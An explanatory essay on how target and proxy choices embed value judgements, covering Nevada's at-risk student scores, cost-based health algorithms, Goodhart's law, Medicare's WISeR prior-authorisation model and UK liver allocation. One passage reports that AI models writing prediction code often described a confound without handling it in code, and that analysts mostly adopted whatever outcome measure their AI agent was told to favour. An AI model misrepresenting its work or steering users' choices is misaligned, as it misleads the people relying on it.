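# Value judgements in objective functions: what AI systems aim at when they optimise human traits, outcomes and choices

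## How a target is chosen and where the value judgement enters

A predictive system estimates something about people from recorded data, and a ranking system puts people or things in order. Hospitals use such software to pick patients for extra care, and social media companies use it to decide which post a person sees first. Every such system has an objective function, the quantity its builders designed it to make as large or as small as possible. The builders must decide what counts as a better result when they choose that quantity, before any of the mathematics. This choice sometimes goes unnoticed. A spam filter raises few questions of value because people roughly agree on which e-mails are spam, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes, but they agree much less on what makes a good employee.

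### From a construct to a ranked list

Suppose a school has 100 pupils in one year group and 20 places in a tutoring programme, and the head teacher wants the places to go to the pupils who need them. Need is a construct, meaning something people care about but cannot record directly. The school's database does record attendance, marks and suspensions, and whether pupils who have already left graduated on time. The school therefore chooses failure to graduate on time as its target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome that a model will predict. This outcome is also a proxy for need. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses "proxy" to mean a stand-in for a quality of interest that nobody has observed or measured well.

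The remaining steps are mechanical. A program compares former pupils' records with whether they graduated on time and fits a model, a formula that turns a current pupil's record into a score, here the predicted chance of not graduating on time. Staff sort the 100 pupils by score and offer places to the top 20. None of these steps can repair a bad label. Developers train and test the model against the same label, so a model that predicts the wrong thing very well gets an excellent test result. Passi and Barocas make this point about arrests, which developers use as a proxy for crime although arrest records are racially skewed.

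Nevada does something similar statewide. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Infinite Campus uses about 70 data points on each pupil to score the likelihood of graduating on time. The score is between 50 and 150, according to Education Week (2024), and can change from day to day. The state counts pupils in the lowest fifth as "at-risk". In fiscal year 2025 a district received an extra $3,294 for each of them, unless it already received extra money for that pupil as an English learner or through special education.

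From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9 but no guidelines on how to act on it, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Teachers had to decide whom to help and how, and two teachers with the same list of high scores could reasonably make different choices.

### Where someone has to judge what is better

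The head teacher's word "need" could mean at least three things: being likely to fail, being poor, or being able to gain a lot from tutoring. Each meaning produces a different list of pupils. A pupil who has a 5% chance of graduating with or without a tutor is at the top of a list ordered by risk of failing and at the bottom of one ordered by gain from tutoring.

Nevada changed its construct in this way, and the change moved a lot of money. The state used to define at-risk pupils by family income but switched to predicted failure to graduate, according to New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024). Minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) compare the graduation score with direct certification, a low-income measure based on a family's use of public assistance. About 140,000 pupils count as at-risk under the income measure and about 60,000 under the score.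 Most of the 60,000 are poor, but only 36% of the directly certified pupils are at-risk by the score. Renee Fairless, the principal of a Las Vegas charter school with many children in poverty, saw a sharp drop in the number of her pupils whom the state identified as needing more resources, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*. Tanner and colleagues see the smaller group as an advantage because it directs money more precisely at the risk of not graduating, but it is an advantage only to someone who thinks the money is for preventing that risk.

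Once people have agreed on a construct, they still need a proxy for it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that many American school districts use to measure teachers' effectiveness. The construct is the teacher's contribution to learning, and the proxy is the change in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 from such a model one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Often several proxies look reasonable, and the verdict on a model can depend heavily on which one the evaluator picked. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets out this problem formally. The best-known faulty proxy comes from American health care, where companies used the cost of a patient's care to represent the patient's need for it.

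A proxy can also mislead because the organisation's past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose a school's former pupils were of two types. Half of the type A pupils had tutoring, and 10% of those failed to graduate, compared with 50% of the type A pupils without tutoring. The recorded failure rate for type A is therefore 30%. No type B pupil had tutoring, and 40% of them failed. A model that predicts recorded outcomes will rate type B as the higher risk, although type A pupils are more likely to fail without tutoring and the school has good evidence that tutoring works for them. The school needed to predict a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would happen to the same pupil under a different decision. If X is a pupil's record, Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without tutoring, the model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for pupils with that record,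 but the school needed E[Y(0) | X]. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes the same fault in child protection, where a model that ignores the effect of past investigations will screen out the families most likely to benefit from one.

A simple remedy is to train the model only on pupils who had no tutor. This works if the database contains every factor that influenced both who got a tutor and who graduated, and if some pupils of every kind had no tutor. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether AI models would apply a suitable remedy when asked to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, none of the six older models did so in child welfare or health care, while five newer ones did so in 23% of their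 child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. Without such help, in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers and 40% of their health-care answers, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not deal with this adequately. These failures matter more if analysts leave the choice of target to the AI, and many do. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

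Choosing a target also means choosing a time frame. A seven-year-old will not graduate for a decade, but an end-of-term test gives a result within weeks. A school that aims at the test will favour whatever help shows results quickly. Child protection agencies face the same choice, and Coston and colleagues mention two candidate outcomes with different windows: a second report to the hotline within, say, six months, or removal of the child from home within two years. Another choice is how long a score should count. Tanner and colleagues found that the number of at-risk pupils in Nevada stayed fairly stable between two school years, but which pupils were counted changed a good deal, more than it would have under direct certification. The state's targeting becomes sharper, but school budgets become harder to plan.

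Someone also has to decide whose outcomes count and against whom each person is ranked. Nevada ranks pupils across the whole state and classes the lowest fifth as at-risk, so a struggling district can have many at-risk pupils and a prosperous one very few. If each school had to name its own lowest fifth, every school would have the same share. Under either method, a fifth of Nevada's pupils would still be classed as at-risk even if every pupil became twice as likely to graduate. The Nevada Commission on School Funding (2026) records that it voted in March 2024 to remove the fixed fifth and let the state board decide the number, but the rule was still in the law in May 2026.

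Sometimes an organisation chooses a target that benefits itself. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship could pay full tuition for one poor student. If the university splits that money into four scholarships, it can attract four wealthier students who pay the rest of their fees, and it ends up with $240,000 more over four years. A different goal, such as the most diverse intake that reaches a certain graduation rate, would have produced different offers.

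A score that combines more than one outcome needs weights, which set how much each outcome counts relative to the others. Suppose the school cares about dropping out and about failing mathematics. Dana has a 10% risk of dropping out and an 80% risk of failing mathematics, while Eli's risks are 40% and 30%. With equal weights Dana scores 0.45 and Eli 0.35, so Dana gets the place. If dropping out has a weight of 0.8 and mathematics 0.2, Dana scores 0.24 and Eli 0.38, so Eli gets it. The school's records can show how often pupils drop out, but not how bad dropping out is compared with failing mathematics. A school that predicts only one of the two has given the other a weight of zero, probably without meaning to. Coston and colleagues call the disappointment that can follow "omitted payoff bias". The weights in Nevada's funding formula are explicit. In 2025 an English learner brought in an extra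 45% of the basic amount, an at-risk pupil 35% and a gifted pupil 12%.

Even if a school could measure perfectly how much each pupil would gain from tutoring, it would still have to decide how to add up the gains. Suppose one place remains, and tutoring would raise Farah's mark from 30 to 34 and Goran's from 60 to 72. The school would choose Goran if it wanted the largest total gain, and Farah if it wanted to help the worst off. It could also take a middle position and count gains to worse-off pupils for more, but it would then have to choose how much more. Farah would get the place only if a point for her were worth more than three points for Goran. This conflict can also arise in practice. When Nevada gave intensive support to its lowest-rated schools, scores in mathematics and English generally improved, particularly in Clark County, but Tanner and colleagues found somewhat smaller effects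 for at-risk pupils than for their classmates. If tutoring works the same way, a school that maximises total gain would pass over some of the pupils in most difficulty.

### Three accounts of a good life

Choosing a construct raises the older question of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, a scheme that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

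Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience and little suffering. The natural target is a report of how people feel, such as a pain rating or the answer to a short daily question about mood. A hedonist head teacher might give the tutoring places to the pupils whom school makes most miserable. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experience.

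On the second account, a life goes well when people get what they want. This favours targets that builders can infer from choices, such as who signs up for tutoring, what customers buy and which videos they watch to the end. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's actions suggest they want. But people also act out of habit and on bad information, so many defenders of the account count only the desires a person would have if well informed, and click logs don't record those desires.

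An objective list theorist thinks that some things, typically including knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The target can then be an exam result or years of life, which institutions already record, and this may be part of the appeal. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and it may then apply to people who reject it.

Graduating on time fits most easily on an objective list, but a hedonist could defend it as a route to a happier adulthood, and plenty of pupils want to graduate. So we can't infer a designer's theory of the good life from the target. The theories lead to different choices when their measures conflict, for example when the tutoring that raises marks the most is also the tutoring that pupils hate.

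### What happens to a proxy under pressure

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How far this happens depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system selects for high scores. For example, picking the best of 100 options applies more pressure than picking the better of two.

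Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can break.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. The pupil with the highest risk score is probably in difficulty, and has probably also had some bad luck in the records, such as a bout of flu in the month when the school counted absences.
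- Extremal: very high values of the proxy lie outside the range in which anyone observed its connection with the goal. Ten absences may well mean that a pupil is losing interest in school, while 150 may mean that the family has moved abroad.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that does not touch the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register has improved the marks and taught nobody anything.
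- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the proxy. A district that receives money for each at-risk pupil has a reason to record every late arrival.

The regressional case can be worked out in full. Let G be the goal, say a pupil's true need, and let the proxy be M = G + X, where X is noise and G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.414. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 2.508, so the highest proxy score among 100 pupils is on average 2.508 × 1.414, or about 3.55. Need and noise contribute equally to the variation in M, so on average half of any given score is need (E[G | M = m] = m/2). The pupil at the top of the list therefore has an expected need of about 1.77.

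| Candidates | Expected proxy score of the top candidate | Expected goal value of the same candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between the two columns widens as the number of candidates grows, and so does the disappointment of anybody who takes the score at face value. But the right-hand column keeps rising, so under these assumptions the school still does best to take the pupil with the highest score, though it should expect half of what the score suggests. For this reason *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the regressional case is what the original law was about. The doubt seems fair, since Goodhart wrote of a collapse and the table doesn't show one.

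The problem is worse when errors can be very large. Suppose that a clerical mistake adds 50 to the score of one pupil in a group of 1,000. That pupil now ranks first, and since the mistake could have happened to anyone, the expected need of the top-ranked pupil falls from 2.29 to 0. In a group of ten, such a mistake would probably not have occurred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more generally that whether heavy optimisation goes wrong depends on how often extreme discrepancies between proxy and goal occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that developers cannot locate the point of breakdown beforehand, and concludes that there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. This argument is weaker for a school that picks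 20 pupils out of 100, because the selection is mild and a teacher can read all 20 files before anyone gets a place.

### A faulty proxy and a disputed goal

Goodhart's law assumes that there is a goal and that the proxy falls short of it, but much of the dispute over Nevada's scores is about what the goal should be. If Infinite Campus could predict perfectly which pupils would graduate on time, some complaints would disappear. Tanner and colleagues call the indicator more precise than broad categories such as foster care, provided the algorithm is accurate, and graduation records can be used to test whether it is. But a principal who believes that the money is for children in poverty would object to a perfect forecast as much as to the present one. Most other states define "at-risk" mainly by family poverty, according to minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025), so they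 use the same term as Nevada for a different construct.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what it means. The first kind concerns the assumptions of a measurement and can arise among people who understand the construct in the same way. The second kind concerns values, and they want people to discuss it openly, because those affected by a system can seldom follow the dispute once it takes the form of competing formulas. Coston and colleagues similarly separate validity, whether a model predicts what its makers think it predicts, from value alignment, whether its goals and behaviour fit the values of the people concerned. They put validity first because it is hard to judge whether a system fits people's values before knowing what it measures.

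In practice, disputes about measurement and disputes about goals overlap, and values affect measurement too. A school that decides which errors in its attendance data are worth fixing also decides whose absences matter. Imagining a perfect forecast still helps to distinguish the two kinds of dispute. If an objection would disappear once the target could be measured without error, the problem is the proxy, and better data or a better label may fix it. If the objection would remain, people disagree about the goal, and making the model more accurate will only advance one side's goal more efficiently.

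## Predicting medical cost to find patients who need care

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Patients who join get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and coordinated treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

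The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received information about them and considered whether they would benefit.

The hospital wanted to know who would gain most from the programme. This is hard to predict because it requires comparing each patient's future with and without the extra help. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. The software's manufacturer made a further substitution, using the coming year's total medical spending as the target variable. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race.

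This was normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies have developed similar tools.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The patients' average age was 51 and all were insured, 71% of them commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score reflected need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

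Test results showed the same pattern. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier research on blood sugar and death rates suggests that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking it against its own label, cost, would have revealed almost nothing. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

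Equally ill patients did not cost the same. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. They had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to costs that insurance does not cover, such as time off work, child care and transport to a clinic, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the recommended preventive care.

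An accurate forecast of cost can be a poor measure of need. Let N be the number of conditions a patient has, and k the average yearly spending per condition in that patient's group. Expected cost is then C = kN, so a patient with a predicted cost of C has N = C/k conditions. In a group with a lower k, the same predicted cost means more illness. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Spending per condition | Conditions at a score of $8,000 | Score with four conditions |
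|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | $2,000 | 4 | $8,000 |
| Black patients | $1,600 | 5 | $6,400 |

With a cut-off of $8,000, a White patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. A more accurate model would not help, because $6,400 is the correct forecast for a Black patient with four. Leaving race out of the inputs would not help much, since last year's claims already reflect that the patient received less care. This simplified example would produce the study's gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions if spending per condition were about 21% lower for Black patients.

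The mildest form of Goodhart's law concerns random error, which puts some of the wrong people from every group on the list. When cost is used as a measure of need, the error is consistently in one direction for one group, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

To estimate how many places were at stake, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different selection. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and gave the White patient's place to the Black patient whenever the latter had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

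Doctors took part in enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.83). If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the Black share would have been 26.9%.

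### Training the model on something else

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. They trained all three in the same way and left out race. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

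| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three were reasonably good at finding the other outcomes too. The Black share of the top group almost doubled between the first row and the last, but a developer who compared the models on accuracy alone might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

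Even the last row is far below 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate beforehand, and it only ever replaced White patients with Black ones. The 46.5% is therefore a better measure of the disparity in health than of what a hospital could expect from a new label, for which 26.7% is more useful.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. Together they tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This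 is good evidence that changing the label can fix much of the fault with little effort. It doesn't show that anyone became healthier, and claims data cannot determine how much weight the index should give to health relative to cost.

### Which patients should the programme look for?

Suppose the programme has one place left and four candidates. Hana takes a very expensive cancer drug and already has excellent care. Ivan has seven conditions, all under control. Joyce keeps going into hospital with heart failure, but she already has a specialist nurse, and a second would add little. Kofi has badly controlled diabetes and misses appointments because he has no transport, which the programme could arrange.

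| Patient | Total cost next year | Avoidable cost | Active conditions | Hospital days the programme would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | $90,000 | $3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Ivan | $20,000 | $5,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Joyce | $45,000 | $30,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Kofi | $15,000 | $10,000 | 3 | 8 |

Each column puts a different patient first. All the numbers could be perfectly accurate and the hospital would still have to choose a column.

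Expected benefit seems closest to the programme's purpose, since giving a place to a patient it cannot help achieves nothing. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue for judging medical algorithms in roughly this way, by their consequences for patients and society rather than by whether they select equal shares of each racial group. They give the example of lung cancer screening, where equal rates would include some Asian and Hispanic people whose risk is so low that the scan would probably do them more harm than good, and would leave out some Black people who would benefit. The complaint about the care-management scores still holds, because it did not depend on equal shares. Black patients deserved more places because they were sicker than White patients with the same scores.

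But benefit can be measured in several ways, and the measures can conflict. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a medical programme that can raise a patient's costs while improving their health. A hospital that measured benefit in dollars might turn that patient away. Benefit is also harder to estimate than cost, because it depends on what would have happened to the patient under a different decision.

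A benefit label can also reproduce social disadvantage. Coots and colleagues report this worry about models that predict how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model may give them lower scores for reasons that have little to do with how well screening works.

As with the tutoring places, someone who prioritises the worst off might give the place to Ivan, who has the most conditions, even though it would help Kofi more.

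The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness. A simple count gives a thyroid disorder the same weight as heart failure. It also misses undiagnosed conditions, which are more common in people who see doctors less often. Coots and colleagues point out that a model trained on diabetes diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with poor access to care, while a blood test given to everyone would avoid this problem. The switch from cost to recorded conditions therefore probably removed only part of the error in the care-management scores.

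### Asking patients instead of doctors

Medical software often learns from doctors' judgements, which can miss more in one group than in another. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain on average than White patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. Either the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the knee has damage that the standard grades leave out. Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this by training a model to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays, instead of predicting the radiologists' grades.

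*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score for each knee on a standard questionnaire. The patients were between 45 and 79 and had osteoarthritis of the knee or a high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. They measured the racial disparity as the difference in average pain that remained between groups after they controlled for severity, and measured disparities between social classes the same way.

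The network predicted reported pain 61% better than the traditional measures did and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. Because the network worked from the images, this suggests that some of the unexplained pain has a visible cause in the knee that the usual grading misses. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes the disparities in X-ray assessment as eliminated, which is too strong, because five times a small share can still leave much of the gap unexplained. But it is right that training a model to agree with clinicians treats their current performance as the upper limit.

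Obermeyer and colleagues looked for a fault in software already in use, whereas Pierson and colleagues built theirs to reduce a disparity, a difference that *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes as new. In both studies, the improvement came from changing the label, which also changed whose assessment counted. A hedonist would welcome a target that comes directly from the person in pain. But people use pain scales differently, and a patient on strong painkillers may report little pain from a badly damaged joint. A surgeon with few operating slots would also want to know whose pain an operation would relieve, which reported pain alone does not show.

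### Is cost a defensible target?

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every patient in the same unit. It also gives a rough way to weight different conditions, since heart failure usually costs more to treat than a thyroid disorder. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable because one aim of the programme is to reduce spending, and the patients who will cost the most might offer the largest savings.

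The convenience of the data is a weak reason for predicting cost. The manufacturer counted active chronic conditions in its national data when it checked the study, so another measure was available. Measuring all patients in dollars also doesn't make their health needs comparable, because a dollar of spending corresponded to more illness in Black patients than in White ones.

The payer's interest is a better reason, and the retraining experiment offers a way to test it. An insurer can save only on avoidable spending, and most of Hana's $90,000 pays for a cancer drug that she needs whether or not a nurse telephones her. In the experiment, the top group from the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of the spending on emergencies and hospital stays, and the top group from the avoidable-cost model for 21.5%. So an insurer that cared only about savings would probably have done better with avoidable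 cost, and the Black share of the top group would also have risen from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable cost, almost as much as the total-cost model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because not every hospital stay is preventable and the programme may not prevent the ones that are, but total cost looks like a poor proxy for savings as well as for need.

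An insurer could accept all this and switch to predicting avoidable cost, but still prioritise an expensive patient over one who is suffering, and the disagreement would then be about the goal. The care-management programmes had a stated aim of finding patients with complex needs and a less visible goal of saving money. Saving money is an explicit goal of a Medicare programme that began in 2026.

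### Paying contractors a share of what Medicare saves

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started the programme on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) schedules it to run until the end of 2031. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask for approval before giving one of these treatments. Otherwise, a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS chose private technology companies as the contractors for their experience with tools such as artificial intelligence.

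CMS pays them, in the words of CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*, "based on a share of averted expenditures". When a contractor refuses a request, and the refusal stands, its payment is

payment = B × (1 − d) × r × q

where B is the average amount that Medicare pays for the treatment in that region, d is the share of such claims that Medicare used to deny anyway, r is the contractor's percentage and q is an adjustment for quality. Suppose that a treatment costs $10,000, that Medicare used to deny 3% of claims for it, and that the contractor's percentage is 10% with no deduction for quality. The contractor earns $970 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The term d is a sensible correction, because it stops contractors from taking credit for refusals that would have happened without them.

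CMS has tried to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like at the contractor's expense. A contractor gets only one payment per patient and treatment, and loses it if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and cuts the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate.

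Most of these protections work only if somebody contests the refusal. If the doctor gives up, the company earns as much from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one unless an audit finds it. Doctors with little time for paperwork may give up more often, and if their patients are poorer than average, the errors would again fall mainly on poorer patients. The formula also leaves out what happens to the patient next. CMS plans to monitor whether patients who don't get an injection end up with surgery or more pain medication, but the quality adjustment currently covers only accuracy and timeliness. The formula sets the companies' income and does not train their software, but a company that decides how strict its software should be has a financial reason to make it stricter.

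So far the programme has reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett published the first study in October 2026, using health records that were not limited to Medicare patients. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises their figures for the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other treatments in the programme fell by 22% in the six states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out changed little, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. The effect weakened in the second quarter.

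The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the treatment they went without. This is the main question, because CMS defines waste as spending that it could cut without harming patients' health, and an unpaid claim is only a proxy for that. The savings may also be limited. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the treatments in the programme, and that this spending grew largely because of higher prices, which refusals do not directly affect.

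The launch went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. Some contractors blamed a rushed start. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State told their trade association that approval now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes reports of harm to patients in about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. The letters to contractors, which the group obtained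 later, do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Better software and more staff could fix the delays, but they would not satisfy people who object to giving a company a financial interest in refusing care, or who think a small chance of relief from back pain is worth Medicare's money. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a proposal to end the programme. As of December 2026, it is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

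## Ranking liver patients by life-years gained

American hospitals wanted to know which patients would gain most from extra care, but they predicted cost instead because gain is hard to predict. The United Kingdom's transplant service tries to predict gain itself. Since March 2018, its National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the waiting list by how much longer each is predicted to live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. The scheme aims to gain more life-years from each donated liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Allen, Taylor and colleagues write in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that they know of no earlier scheme that offered organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres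 by geographical zone, and doctors at each centre chose a patient mainly by need.

*Your voice matters* (2025), from the patient charity the British Liver Trust, explains three goals the service had considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patient first. Ranking by utility favours the patient who would live longest with the new liver. Ranking by benefit favours the patient who would gain the most years from a transplant, such as someone who would die soon without one and live long with one.

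The choice of benefit followed from an instruction the service gave a working group in November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A service that counted survival from the operation could improve its results by choosing fitter patients and leaving the sickest to die on the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* confirms that the UK judges its scheme from registration, so deaths on the list count against the scheme.

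### From a donor to a named patient

The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors pick the recipient.

When a liver from a brain-death donor becomes available, the service first looks for patients in several priority groups, including people whose livers have suddenly failed, children with a rare liver cancer and patients who need more than one organ. If surgeons can split the liver, they offer part of it to a child or a small adult.

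If no priority patient takes the liver, a computer chooses at random between two lists of adults. It has a 90% chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking the list for "variant syndromes", which include constant, severe itching. The variant list ranks patients by waiting time. Its 10% share of livers matches its share of new registrations and isn't based on any estimate of benefit.

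On the main list, the program takes patients with a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. One model, M1, predicts how long each would survive on the waiting list without a transplant. A second, M2, predicts how long each would survive after receiving this liver. Both stop counting after five years. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference:

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

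Here T₁ is the number of years the patient would live with this liver, T₀ is the number without a transplant, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The "min" replaces any number above five with five, so surviving 6 years after the operation counts the same as surviving 30.

| Type of data | What the models use |
|---|---|
| Patient's situation | Age, disease group, year of registration, whether in hospital, kidney support, earlier abdominal surgery, fluid in the abdomen |
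| Patient's blood tests | Creatinine, bilirubin, clotting, sodium, albumin |
| Liver cancer patients only | Hepatitis C, highest level of a tumour marker, size of the largest tumour, number of tumours |
| Donor | Age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood group match with the patient, whether the liver is suitable for splitting |

Since the donor's data affect the prediction, the order can change from one liver to the next. The service calculates each score to five decimal places and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. The patient's centre has 45 minutes to reply, and if it declines, the next patient gets the offer.

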